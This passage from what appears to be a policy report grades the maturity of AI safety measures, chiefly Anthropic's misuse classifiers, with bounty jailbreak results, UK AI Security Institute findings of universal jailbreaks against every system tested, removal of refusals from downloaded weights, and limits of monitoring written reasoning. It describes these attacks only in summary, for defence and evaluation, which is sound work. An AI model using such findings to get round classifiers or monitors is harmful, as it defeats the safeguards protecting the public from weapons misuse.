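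Software, not paid attackers, generated the 10,000 jailbreak attempts in this test, some of them designed to get around classifiers. The 3,000 hours of human attacks and the 0.38-point rise in refusals therefore belong to two different systems, and quoting them together would describe a system that nobody had tested. When Sharma and colleagues applied the new method to the prototype's wider range of weapons, the system refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

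### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to try to get a system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons that its classifiers were meant to block. 339 people got past the first question. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another's was borderline universal. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

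Within weeks of the paper, a larger group of people had done what the first group could not. The classifiers still held up better than this suggests. Anthropic later estimated that each of the four had needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. The challenge also gave attackers advantages they would not have had in practice. An automatic grader told them immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have repaired them in a product.

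### Into use with Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it ran classifiers on real conversations as a precaution. The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

The threat model was also narrow, covering people with basic technical training who would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. When Anthropic announced the safeguards, it said they were not meant to stop every jailbreak or to keep users from learning single facts that are easy to find elsewhere.

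Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains why the company thought this was enough. It acknowledges that the large human tests had used earlier classifiers, and that the ones in the product were smaller and tuned to refuse less, so there was "no guarantee" that they were as robust. To compare the two, Anthropic ran stored attacks from its first bounty programme against the prototype, which blocked 93.1% of them, and the new system, which blocked 98.3%. But people had devised those attacks against an early version, so the comparison doesn't show how the new system would fare against attacks designed for it. Anthropic also paid people to attack the new classifiers before launch. They and other testers found a few jailbreaks that might have worked, and the company says it had effective fixes for all of them.

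At this stage, Anthropic added a plan for when the classifier failed. It kept paying for reports of universal jailbreaks, with rewards of up to $26,000, and hired firms to look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets. Slower, more accurate classifiers checked conversations afterwards. When someone found a jailbreak, a language model would write many variations of it, and the developers would retrain the classifier on them.

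In a test on about 16,000 old prompts, training on variations of the earlier half cut the success rate of the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took one to two hours, although installing it could take days. The training also raised false positives on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

Anthropic expected that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most 10 to 20% of days. This forecast is a more useful description of the protection than a claim that nobody can break it, because others can later compare the forecast with what happened.

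### The successor of January 2026

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) again attacked the previous generation of classifiers. They found two kinds of attack that succeeded because the classifiers checked requests and answers separately, so they trained one classifier to read both together. It worked better but took 50% more compute to run.

The final design reduces the added compute by screening exchanges in two stages. A linear probe first checks activations that the chatbot has to calculate anyway, which takes almost no extra compute, and passes only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier. Out of 100,000 exchanges, the probe passes on about 5,500, and the system refuses about 50.

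Cunningham and colleagues paid outsiders to attack each version. They counted a serious break when one method answered more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

| System | Serious breaks | Breaks per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
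| One classifier for both sides | 2 in 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in stages | 5 in 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final version, with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The extra computing required has clearly fallen. Anthropic puts it at roughly 1% for the final version, compared with 23.7% a year earlier. The gain in robustness is less certain because it rests on so few breaks. If the final version were only as robust as the previous generation, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious breaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none.

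The company also reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. In the table, however, Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.073% for their own version of the previous generation, which makes the drop only about a third.

The final version's refusal rate comes from a month-long shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the system scored live conversations without acting on the scores. Such a trial measures running costs and refusals well, but because it blocks nothing, it can't show whether users would complain about refusals or how attackers would adapt.

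No attacker in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,700 hours. There is reason for caution, because expert attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the previous version, using automated tools and substantial effort, even though no participant in the programme found a method that got it to answer all eight questions about as fully as an unprotected model. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking various versions.

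### Fable 5 and the return of broad refusals

A classifier that refuses only one exchange in 2,000 may still need further work. When Anthropic launched the more capable Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company's tests showed the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. For Opus 4, Anthropic had been concerned with people who had basic technical training, but for Fable 5 it also cited American intelligence on states with weapons programmes.

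Fable 5 passes blocked questions to Opus 5, which has less knowledge of biology, instead of refusing them. Anthropic expected this to frustrate people with harmless questions, but the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

In August the company rewrote the list of allowed subjects with advice from experts and retrained the classifier. In its own testing, the number of biology questions diverted to Opus 5 fell by about 85%. People can now ask Fable 5 questions such as what a blood test means. The system still diverts questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists can't use Fable 5 for much of their work.

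Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches dangerous content but doesn't report how much it misses. Outsiders therefore know that the burden on users fell but can't tell whether protection also weakened.

Changing the rules on what users may ask can also reduce false positives without making a classifier more accurate. Anthropic reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity for the next version, Fable 5.1, which it attributes partly to now letting users ask the model to find flaws in software.

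### What the UK AI Security Institute found

The best independent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The institute's experts attacked the biological safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. They needed 10 minutes to defeat the first and more than seven hours to defeat the second, about 40 times as long. The institute expects a novice would take far longer.

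This supports Anthropic's claim that safeguards of this kind can make an attacker's work much harder. However, the institute does not name the two systems, and two are too few to establish a trend. The institute also found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, and the answers obtained with them were almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

Anthropic had found it somewhat reassuring that many jailbreaks make a model less competent. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, one attack cut a model's score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 32%, but another cut it only to 49%. Together with the institute's results, this suggests that the loss of competence depends on the attack, and that a skilled attacker can keep most of the model's ability.

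Progress was also uneven. Simple, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, and the institute often found it much easier to get dangerous answers on subjects other than biology. More capable models were hardly any more robust, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute concluded that a safeguard's strength depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into it. These tests covered systems released up to October 2025, so the times may be quite different for late-2026 models.

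### The limit to hosted models

Classifiers protect only models that a company runs on its own computers, since anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the classifiers. The UK institute found that people can also cheaply remove the refusal behavior trained into a downloaded model.

The classifiers therefore depend on the company's ability to keep its weights secret. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it announced more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. One limits how fast data can leave its systems. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them at that speed, and the company might notice.

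Other developers' models also limit how long classifiers can restrict access to a dangerous ability. The institute cites outside estimates that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, an ability that classifiers guard today could appear within months in a model without them. The institute still sees value in the delay, since governments and companies can use the time to prepare.

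### How a measure loses maturity

Developers also check the reasoning that many models write out before they answer for signs of deception or rule-breaking. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of its predecessors. Evidence that a monitor worked on an earlier model therefore doesn't establish that it will work on a new one.

Anthropic's newest classifiers depend on the model even more directly. They use a probe that reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other models have different activations, so the developers need to train and test a new probe for each model.

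Some of the evidence stays valid longer than the rest. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers that were guarding two different Claude models, and argued that the difference between the models mattered little because robustness depends mainly on the classifier. That is reasonable when the models are similar, but the UK institute warns that a much more capable model may understand disguised requests that the classifier can't.

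For Opus 4, Anthropic committed to reviewing its case for the safeguards at least once a year, and to revisiting the same questions before releasing a significantly different model or a new form of access, such as fine-tuning. An annual review alone would be too slow, because within a few months in 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, retrained its biology classifier and released Fable 5.1.

### What the measures in use have in common

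The closest parallel to Anthropic's classifiers is SynthID-Text, a watermark that Google tested on nearly 20 million live responses. Both developers chose a limited task, whereas a promise to stop all misuse or identify all AI text would have failed at once. The classifiers mainly target long projects to build certain weapons, and the watermark is applied to text from people who mostly have no reason to remove it.

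The same company also runs both the model and the measure, so it can see how they behave together and change either without asking anyone. No single company runs Content Credentials this way. But control isn't enough by itself. OpenAI fully controlled its detector for AI-written text and still withdrew it within six months.

The two measures differ most in how much repeated outside testing they have had. Hundreds of outsiders have attacked the classifiers, and in each round they found weaknesses missed in the one before, much as happened with the many earlier defences that were broken. Independent researchers have had far less opportunity to test text watermarks in commercial use, so there is weaker evidence that the watermarks withstand deliberate attempts to remove them.

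Finally, repairing these classifiers costs money. Anthropic paid attackers $95,000 in the test of the prototype alone, and its later costs include further rewards, monitoring, retraining and the staff who vet biologists for exemptions. A smaller company without this budget could copy the design published in 2025, but its classifiers would have the weaknesses that attackers have found since then.

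## How can the maturity of a safety measure be graded?

The classifiers that guard a commercial chatbot are more mature than unlearning, which researchers have mostly tested on a few open models. It is harder to say how much more mature, or to compare either with a watermark. Aerospace engineers have long graded new technology on readiness scales. Two American safety projects, a jet fuel and an airport scanner, show what such a grade must take into account.

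### Anti-misting fuel and the crash of 1984

When a crash breaks open an aircraft's tanks, the fuel can spray out as a fine mist and burn as a fireball. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) hoped to prevent this with FM-9, an additive whose long-chain molecules keep the fuel from forming a mist. An advisory committee told the FAA that this technology might be the most significant improvement available against fires after a crash. The FAA planned to start with laboratory tests, move on to large-scale ones and finish by crashing an aircraft.

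An FAA study of early test data, some of it from full-scale crash tests, found ample evidence that certain anti-misting fuels could prevent large fireballs in survivable crashes. However, the additive could clog an engine's filters, so each engine needed a device to turn the fuel back into something close to ordinary jet fuel before the engine burned it.

NASA's *Controlled Impact Demonstration* (2009) describes the final test. After more than four years of preparation and 14 preliminary flights, a pilot on the ground flew an obsolete Boeing 720 towards a dry lakebed in California. The aircraft was supposed to land level with its wheels up and slide between steel posts that would slice open the wings but leave the cabin intact. On 1 December 1984, its left wing hit the ground first, the aircraft swung sideways, and a post destroyed an engine on the right wing. The leaking fuel caught fire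 immediately, and firefighters took more than an hour to put it out completely. The FAA gave up trying to make airlines use the additive.

NASA concluded that the fuel had seemed effective in small ground tests but had not reduced the spread or intensity of the fire at full scale. The fuel's supporters replied that it had prevented an even hotter fire. According to *Full-Scale Transport Controlled Impact Demonstration* (Hayduk, 1986), the crash was much more severe than planned. It exposed hydraulic fluid, unexpectedly hot surfaces, and fuel that the engine devices had already converted back to ordinary kerosene, and air flowed over the wreck in ways nobody had tested. Hayduk writes that people generally consider the crash unrepresentative of those in which the fuel would help. But *Controlled Impact Demonstration Review* (1985) reports that investigators judged the impact survivable, with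 every emergency exit still working.

These accounts are compatible, because a crash can be survivable even if the fuel was not designed for it. The FAA had specified in advance the impact it wanted, and the actual impact was different, so on a strict view the planned test never took place. A passenger could fairly object that real accidents also differ from the planned conditions.

A single crash would have been weak evidence even if everything had gone well. One success in one trial is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%, by the same calculation that applies to a chatbot with 20 refusals in a row.

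The sociologist Harry Collins (1988) distinguished between an experiment, whose outcome nobody yet knows, and a demonstration, which is staged to convince an audience of something the organisers already believe. Collins and Pinch (2002), in *Crash!*, discuss the fuel test together with a British crash staged the same year. The public was worried about the flasks, strong containers in which Britain's electricity board moved spent nuclear fuel by rail, so the board drove a train into one at a hundred miles an hour in front of television cameras. Afterwards its chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, said that people who still had doubts were "not going to be convinced by anything". Millions of viewers saw the flask survive one collision, but they learned little about whether it would survive other accidents, such as a long fire.

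The American test had "demonstration" in its name, but it was more like an experiment because its organisers learned something they did not expect. This matters for grading because a measure deserves credit for passing a test only if it could have failed. A public contest with prizes for breaking a chatbot's classifiers meets that condition much better than a showcase of prototypes that a ministry has paid for.

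### The airport "puffers"

In the second case, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs security checks at American airports, installed explosives trace portals before anyone had shown that they worked in an airport. These machines, also called "puffers", blew air at passengers and analysed the loosened particles for traces of explosives. The TSA wanted them quickly after suicide bombers attacked Russian airliners in 2004.

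*Aviation Security* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes what went wrong. Tests in 2004 and 2005 had suggested that earlier models were unreliable, and TSA had not tested the models it finally chose in working airports. TSA began installing them in July 2005 anyway, intending to solve the problems later. It bought 207 machines and sent 101 of them to 36 airports, then halted the programme in June 2006.

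General Electric had made 71 of the installed machines. On average they were available 98.05% of the time, just short of the 98.38% TSA required of each. But they averaged only 559 hours between critical failures, and TSA required 1,460. If each machine ran for 16 hours a day, the 71 machines together would have had about two critical failures a day, compared with fewer than one if they had met the requirement.

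Airport dirt and humidity caused some of the breakdowns. The machines also used up filters faster and cost more to install and maintain than expected. TSA had run trials for several months in several airports without noticing the high failure rate, and one official told GAO that those trials had produced too little data. This is plausible because, if failures happen at random, a machine that fails every 559 hours on average has about a 41% chance of getting through a 500-hour trial without one.

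GAO found two other mistakes that are easy to repeat with software. TSA tested the machines against only some of its 157 requirements, and its officials could not say which. The manufacturers also supplied different configurations for the field trials from those that had passed in the laboratory, so the two sets of results were not for the same machine. The manufacturers needed more than six months to recreate the original configurations.

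American City & County's *“Puffer” Bomb Screeners Offer Questionable Effectiveness* puts the price of each bomb-screening machine at about $160,000 and the cost of the whole programme at $30 million. Lawrence Journal-World's *‘Puffer’ machines scrapped at airports* reports that maintenance had cost more than $6 million since 2005. Only 22 machines were still at airports by September 2009.

Even a reliable puffer might not have made flying safer. GAO pointed out that nobody had shown that the machines increased security at the checkpoint. TSA later told GAO that it had completed operational testing of its body scanners before their deployment was fully under way.

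### NASA's nine levels

NASA's technology readiness levels (TRLs) are the best-known way to record how far the testing of a technology has progressed. The levels run from 1 to 9 and depend mainly on where somebody has shown the technology working. Here is how they might apply to a photo-sharing platform's detector for AI images:

| Level | What people have shown | The image detector |
|---|---|---|
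| 1 | The basic principle | Researchers notice that AI images contain unusual noise |
| 2 | A possible use | Somebody proposes a detector based on the noise |
| 3 | A proof of concept | The detector separates 500 hand-picked files |
| 4 | Parts that work together in a laboratory | It runs with the upload software on a test server |
| 5 | Parts that work in realistic conditions | It scores a sample of real uploads |
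| 6 | A prototype that works in realistic conditions | The whole system handles a copy of a day's traffic |
| 7 | A prototype that works in actual operation | It scores live uploads in a pilot |
| 8 | A finished system that passes its tests | The final version meets its targets for errors, speed and cost |
| 9 | A system proven in use | It has kept meeting them for months |

Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026, *RAIL*) review how researchers have adapted the scale to AI. In the European Commission's version, levels 1 to 4 correspond to the laboratory, 5 and 6 to realistic or simulated conditions, and 7 to 9 to actual operation.

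On this scale, the 1984 crash was an attempt to reach level 7. TSA bought puffers as if they were at level 9, although the field trials justified level 7 at most, and only for the earlier models. GAO considers readiness levels when it reviews large government purchases, because an agency that buys too early pays for the remaining development itself. Its report on the puffers compared TSA with leading commercial firms, which don't invest heavily in a design until it has proved stable and able to meet its requirements. Before starting production, these firms also want evidence that they can make the product reliably and at the planned cost.

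### Levels that can go down

A spacecraft part that has reached level 9 usually stays there if nobody changes it, but an AI system can get worse without any change to its code because its users and the files they send it change. The image detector may reach level 8 in March and then miss most images from a generator released in April.

Lavin and colleagues (2022) designed a version of the scale for machine learning that allows for this. It has ten levels, numbered 0 to 9, with formal reviews between them. It also includes "switchbacks", in which a team returns to an earlier level when it finds a problem. In the example, the platform would send the detector back to the laboratory for retraining and then repeat the later tests. Because switchbacks are part of the process, the team can admit a problem without declaring the project a failure.

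Vasquez and colleagues explain that Lavin and colleagues also give a system the level of its least mature essential part. A system that combines a well-tested detector with an untested appeals process would get the level of the appeals process.

Lavin and colleagues use "proof of concept" for a later stage than most researchers do. At that stage, a team has to replace its clean research data with noisy real-world data. Lavin and colleagues would call a 500-file test on hand-picked images only a "proof of principle". A minister who hears that a tool has passed the "proof of concept" stage needs to ask which meaning the speaker intends.

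Vasquez and colleagues combine several of these scales into one. They first assign a level according to where the tests took place, then lower it if there is evidence of a weakness elsewhere, such as doubts about whether the developers may legally use their data. A system reaches level 9 only if its operators monitor its performance and have a process for retraining it. Vasquez and colleagues also grade a technology on how broadly its developers claim it works. If a filter has worked against questions about chemical weapons but its developer says that it stops all dangerous requests, it is graded on the broader claim and will usually receive a lower level than it would for the narrower one.

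### Twenty mechanisms and twelve adversaries

Ansari uses a shorter scale for mechanisms that governments might rely on to oversee AI models in use. He grades six mechanisms for monitoring what a model does, seven for verifying the resulting records and seven for limiting the model:

| Grade | Meaning | Mechanisms | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider has the underlying technology in commercial production | 15 | Filtering a model's outputs |
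| Near-term | The technology exists, but companies need roughly two to three years to integrate it or scale it up | 2 | Certifying that a model ran inside protected hardware |
| Requires R&D | Key components are missing, and the work may take five to ten years | 2 | Proving mathematically which model produced an answer |
| Speculative | Only an academic idea exists | 1 | Measuring the energy that each request uses |

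The grades come mainly from product documentation. Ansari studied Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI in detail and Amazon's Bedrock more briefly. The grades reflect companies' choices as well as technical difficulty. Data centres already have power meters, for example, but no provider reports the energy used by each request, so that mechanism gets the lowest grade. Ansari thinks it could move up to "near-term" within two years if regulators press for it.

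He chooses the more cautious grade when academic papers and company documents disagree about how ready a mechanism is. If the papers don't discuss adversaries, he grades the mechanism as if it faced them.

Vasquez and colleagues do the opposite and ignore anything that a description leaves out. That makes sense for grading projects from short descriptions, because a student may not have mentioned where her data came from. It would be a poor rule for safety measures, because a company that has never tested whether its watermark survives paraphrasing could keep a high maturity level by publishing nothing on the subject.

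Ansari then checks each mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary. He considers four roles (the model's developer, a company that deploys it, an end user, and someone who retrains it or builds software around it) at three levels of capability. The following mechanisms all have the top grade for readiness:

| Mechanism | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing an AI agent's use of tools | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
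| Counting the text processed per request | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Filtering outputs | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Monitoring written reasoning | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Logging the sources a model retrieves | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Logging sources is "currently deployable" but inadequate against any of the twelve adversaries. It is still useful when everyone is honest, because a reader can check whether an answer came from the document it cites.

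Pairing each of the fifteen deployable mechanisms with every adversary it applies to gives 119 pairs. Ansari judges the mechanism adequate against the adversary in 36 of them, or about 30%. This isn't a success rate, because some adversaries are far more common than others. But a briefing that reports only that fifteen of twenty mechanisms are deployable would leave out most of what he found.

Output filtering shows why none of the twenty mechanisms is adequate against a deployer with the capabilities of a state. If a government runs the model on its own computers, it also runs the filter and can switch it off. People who retrain a model can also remove protections built into it, although a hosting company can still close their accounts. Ansari therefore describes output filtering as deployable against users when the deployer cooperates, but inadequate against a moderately or highly capable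 person who retrains the model.

Calling a safety measure "deployable" without naming the adversary can lead readers to overestimate or underestimate it. A lawmaker might rely on output filters to restrain a foreign government, or might reject them for a consumer chatbot after hearing that they fail against foreign governments.

Ansari reports his agreement with a second rater, which was exact for five of seven mechanisms, as a quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.74. By convention, this counts as substantial agreement. The ordinary version of kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

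$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed share of exact agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. Observed agreement was five out of seven, or 0.71, so Ansari's unweighted kappa of 0.53 implies that p_e was about 0.39. The weighted kappa is higher because both disagreements were only one step, and on a four-point scale it counts a one-step difference a ninth as much as a three-step difference.

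Seven mechanisms are too few to establish how reliable the grades are. If the raters had disagreed about one more mechanism, the unweighted kappa would have fallen to about 0.3. Ansari himself warns against reading much into the number.

The second rater was more cautious about signing tool use and about monitoring written reasoning. In both cases, companies sell something that falls short of what a regulator would want. For example, they let customers read a model's reasoning, or a summary of it, but the written reasoning may not accurately reflect how the model reached its answer.

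The same problem affects a mechanism that Ansari calls capability-evaluation reporting. He rates it deployable because companies sell tools that test a model and report the result. But he says that reports an outsider could verify still require research, and a regulator who doesn't trust the company would need such reports. If Ansari gave a mechanism the grade of its least mature essential part, as Lavin and colleagues do, this one would drop two steps. Commercial availability can also end, and OpenAI had scheduled one of the products behind this grade to shut down on 30 November 2026.

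### What a single level leaves out

Some researchers doubt that a scale designed for hardware can be made to work for AI. Vasquez and colleagues cite interviews in which defence experts called the ordinary readiness levels ineffective for AI. The interviewers proposed minimum standards for five further qualities and found that commercial systems at level 9 could fall to level 1 under those standards.

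*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* explains the five qualities for military systems. The system should pursue its commanders' goals within their rules (alignment), and tests should give them good reason to trust it (justified confidence). An organisation has to oversee it throughout its life (governance), its training and test data should suit the mission (data readiness), and its operators should know when to rely on it (human readiness). A system has to pass on all five, which makes it harder to declare it ready on the basis of one impressive field trial.

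Such standards address the problem the puffers had. A single score based on availability would have been almost perfect, even though the machines broke down far too often. Grading by the lowest score would have revealed the failure, but it also discards information. A measure that engineers still need to make less expensive could get the same level 4 as one that nobody has yet tested against attacks.

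Graders may also have a stake in the grades they assign, just as companies on both sides of the British scanning dispute stood to gain from making the tools look ready or unready. Graders also rely on product documentation that such companies write. Vasquez and colleagues partly address this in their own system, which uses language models as graders. A final reviewer can confirm or lower the level that the other graders recommend, but cannot raise it above the limits they have set. This guards against grades that are too high, but not against a grader who wants the measure to look immature.

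Graders with no stake in the result also disagree. Vasquez and colleagues describe an automated assistant that matched experts' readiness levels exactly for four of eight prototypes and came within one level for three more. A difference of one level may decide whether an agency buys a prototype if the agency requires level 7 and the prototype is at level 6.

The objection that matters most for AI safety is that NASA designed the levels for environments that don't adapt to defeat a technology. Airport dirt broke the puffers, but once engineers have sealed a machine against dirt, it stays sealed. A person who wants to get a forged picture past a detector will look for its weaknesses, try something else when the first attempt fails, and can tell others what worked.

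Attackers are part of the operational environment, so in principle a security measure hasn't reached level 7 of the scale until it has faced them. But attackers often arrive late, because they have little reason to defeat a measure that nobody relies on. A text watermark could run for a year without any attempt to remove it, then face thousands of attempts once universities start to punish students whose essays carry it. A year without attacks is good evidence about cost and reliability but weak evidence about resistance, so testers also have to attack the measure deliberately.

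### Four measures compared

Ansari's mechanisms include output filters, but not watermarking, unlearning or forensic detection. The table below applies NASA's levels to all four. The grades are this report's own, and no second rater has checked them. Each measure is graded only for conditions in which there is published evidence that it works, and its least mature essential part sets the grade. Each measure gets two grades, one for people who do nothing to defeat it and one for a named adversary.

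| | Text watermarking | Unlearning | Forensic detection | Misuse classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Threat model** | A user has another AI model reword the text | Someone downloads the model and trains it further | A writer runs AI text through a commercial humanizer | A novice needs dozens of answers about a weapon from a hosted chatbot |
| **Scale tested** | Nearly 20 million live responses for quality, but only small published tests of detection | A few open models and about 4,000 questions | Millions of texts in the laboratory, but far fewer files from real circulation | Over a million attempts by paid attackers, and a month of live traffic |
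| **Independence of testing** | Low: mostly developers, plus one inconclusive outside audit | High: several outside teams recovered the knowledge | High: academics have compared many commercial products | Medium: outsiders attack, but Anthropic grades most results |
| **Time in use** | Since 2024 at Google and August 2026 at Anthropic | None reported in these tests | Since 2023 in universities | Since May 2025 |
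| **Cost** | Very little delay, but every provider needs its own detector | Hours of computing, and some loss of useful knowledge | Staff time to check flags, and harm to people wrongly accused | About 1% more computing, plus rewards, monitoring and retraining |
| **Level if nobody resists** | 7 | 4 | 7 for long texts, 5 for video | 8 |
| **Level against the adversary** | 3, for light rewording only | None | 5, for the best product on longer texts | 7 |

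Several of these grades are close calls. For example, Google has added its text watermark to so many real responses that the marking alone might deserve level 9. But a watermark is useful only if somebody can detect it, and no company has published how often its detector finds the mark in text that people have copied and posted. Without that evidence, the whole system stays at level 7.

Unlearning gets level 4 because it worked in the laboratory on the questions that researchers chose. It could not go higher, even without an adversary, because quantisation can restore the removed knowledge. Further training can also restore it, so unlearning gets no level against someone who downloads the model. The grade would be better for a hosted model whose users can only ask questions, but testers would need to attack such a service to find out how much better.

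Forensic detectors vary so much in quality that a single grade would be misleading. The best text detectors get level 7 instead of 8 because a university usually doesn't know the false positive rate for its own students. The claim that "AI content" in general is detectable is broader, so it gets the lower level given to video detection.

Anthropic's classifiers have not earned level 9, although the company monitors them, pays people to break them and retrains them. The company replaces them often, and the newest version has run for only a few months. As with the puffers, one configuration's record does not automatically transfer to the next. Against the novice, the classifiers get level 7, because the attackers in the tests were mostly skilled people working for rewards, and no one has published how real novices fare. The UK AI Security Institute's experts broke the safeguards of every system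 they tested, so the classifiers would get no level against those experts.

A reader who cares most about independent testing could reasonably rank the best text detectors above the classifiers. Fairly modest new evidence would change the levels. If Google or Anthropic let outsiders measure how many watermarked texts its detector recognises after a month on the web, and the results met a stated target, text watermarking could move to level 8 for users who don't try to evade it. If a new humanizer reliably fooled the best text detector, that detector would lose its level against adversaries, even if it performed as well as before on unaltered essays.

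## What should researchers tell policymakers about an early result?

Legislators rarely have time to read the paper behind an early result, and a readiness level gives them too little information to decide what to do about it. Researchers can give them a maturity statement, a one-page summary of what the evidence for a measure shows so far and what is still missing. Most of its contents already appear in guides that researchers have written for one another.

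### What the existing guides ask for

Carlini and colleagues advise researchers who have spent months on a defence to then try as hard as possible to show that it doesn't work. They also advise reporting how an attack's success rate grows as the attacker makes larger changes to the input. An attacker who may change a picture completely can always get a wrong answer, so the success rate should eventually reach 100%. If it doesn't, the attack is probably faulty, and its failure is not evidence that the defence works. Researchers should also report how well the system works when nobody is attacking it, because a defence that harms ordinary performance may not be worth having where attacks are rare.

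*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a 32-item checklist for studies that use machine learning to answer scientific questions. Researchers who use it state which population their claim is about, how large their sample was, why it represents that population, how uncertain their figures are, and where they don't expect the findings to hold. The checklist isn't designed for papers that develop machine learning methods, which include most papers on safety measures, though Kapoor and colleagues think parts of it could be useful there. They note that an earlier checklist for methods papers had no question about the population, because such papers usually aim to improve a benchmark score. A legislator needs to know which population a result applies to, because she is interested in the images on a platform rather than those in a benchmark.

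Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose in *Declare and Justify* that developers who test for dangerous capabilities publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts. A developer who calls a model safe because it failed some tests is assuming that the testers thought of every route to harm, that a model which fails the test tasks would also fail the dangerous ones, and that the testers got the model to do its best. Claims about future models need further assumptions, such as that warning signs will appear early enough for somebody to notice them. Barnett and Thiergart argue that without a justification, nobody should infer anything beyond the specific tests. They would also halt development when the justification is inadequate, and they think many of these assumptions can't currently be justified. A legislator can require the disclosure without requiring the halt.

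The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, uses "likely" to mean a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" to mean at least 90%. It separately states its confidence in a finding, based on the evidence and how far experts agree. The word "reliably" has no such definition in abstracts about AI.

Here is what a maturity statement might contain for the image detector in the 500-file test:

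| Item | What the team could write | Where the practice comes from |
|---|---|---|
| What we showed | The detector wrongly flagged 5 of 250 photographs and missed 10 of 250 AI images. We chose all the images. | Kapoor and colleagues |
| Threat model | None. We tested only unaltered images. | Carlini and colleagues |
| Who tried to defeat it, and for how long | Nobody | Carlini and colleagues |
| Errors at a realistic base rate | If 1% of uploads are AI images, about a third of flags will be correct (plausible range 17% to 60%). | Kapoor and colleagues, who warn that plain accuracy misleads when one class is rare |
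| Cost at volume | Not measured. At five minutes a flag, staff would need about 2,450 hours for every million uploads. | Companies' trials on live traffic |
| What is still missing | A trial on live uploads, an attack by another team, and a way for users to appeal. We are assuming that uploads resemble our test images. | Barnett and Thiergart, for the assumption |
| What would make us withdraw the claim | Another team finds that the detector flags more than 5% of ordinary photographs. | Carlini and colleagues, who want claims that an experiment can contradict |
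| When we will review it | In six months, or sooner if a major new image generator appears | Anthropic's reviews of its safeguards |

The range in the fourth row is wide because the test produced only five false positives.

A small team doesn't have to know what a platform would spend on staff, as long as it says that nobody has measured the cost. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) divides the work in a similar way. Providers supply evidence of what a system can do and where it fails, and the organisations that deploy it have to justify using it in their own setting.

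### Whether guidelines change what researchers report

Only around half of the papers submitted in 2018 to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, included the code and data needed to reproduce their results. The following year the conference introduced a checklist that recommended sharing but didn't require it, and the figure rose to over 75%, according to Kapoor and colleagues. There was no comparison group, so other changes may explain part of the rise. The figures also don't show whether researchers became more candid about the limits of their results.

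Researchers should attach the evidence to a maturity statement rather than promise to share it later. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of 1,792 papers whose authors had said they would provide their data on request. For 1,669 of those papers (93%), the researchers who asked received no data.

Researchers can also fill in a checklist without giving readers much information. A later revision of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) goes through each item in the checklist from Carlini and colleagues' guide. Its entry on the threat model lists features that the defence doesn't have, such as a denoiser, but not the attacker's goals or capabilities. Its entire entry on accuracy without an attack is "We reported."

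Carlini and colleagues had warned that the items on their list were "neither necessary nor sufficient", and they expected that following them blindly would do more harm than good. A year later, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences. Nearly all the developers had tested them with adaptive attacks, as the guide recommends. The guide seems to have influenced what researchers tried, or at least to have described a change already under way, but it did not make their claims reliable.

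There seems to be no comparable evidence that any of these guides changes how policymakers read a result. Barnett and Thiergart's proposed scheme still needs a trial.

### From an abstract to a one-sentence answer

Suppose the team's abstract claims that its method "reliably detects AI-generated images with 97% accuracy". The number is correct, but the sentence doesn't say which images, and "reliably" suggests that the method will keep working elsewhere. The team could send a legislator this note instead:

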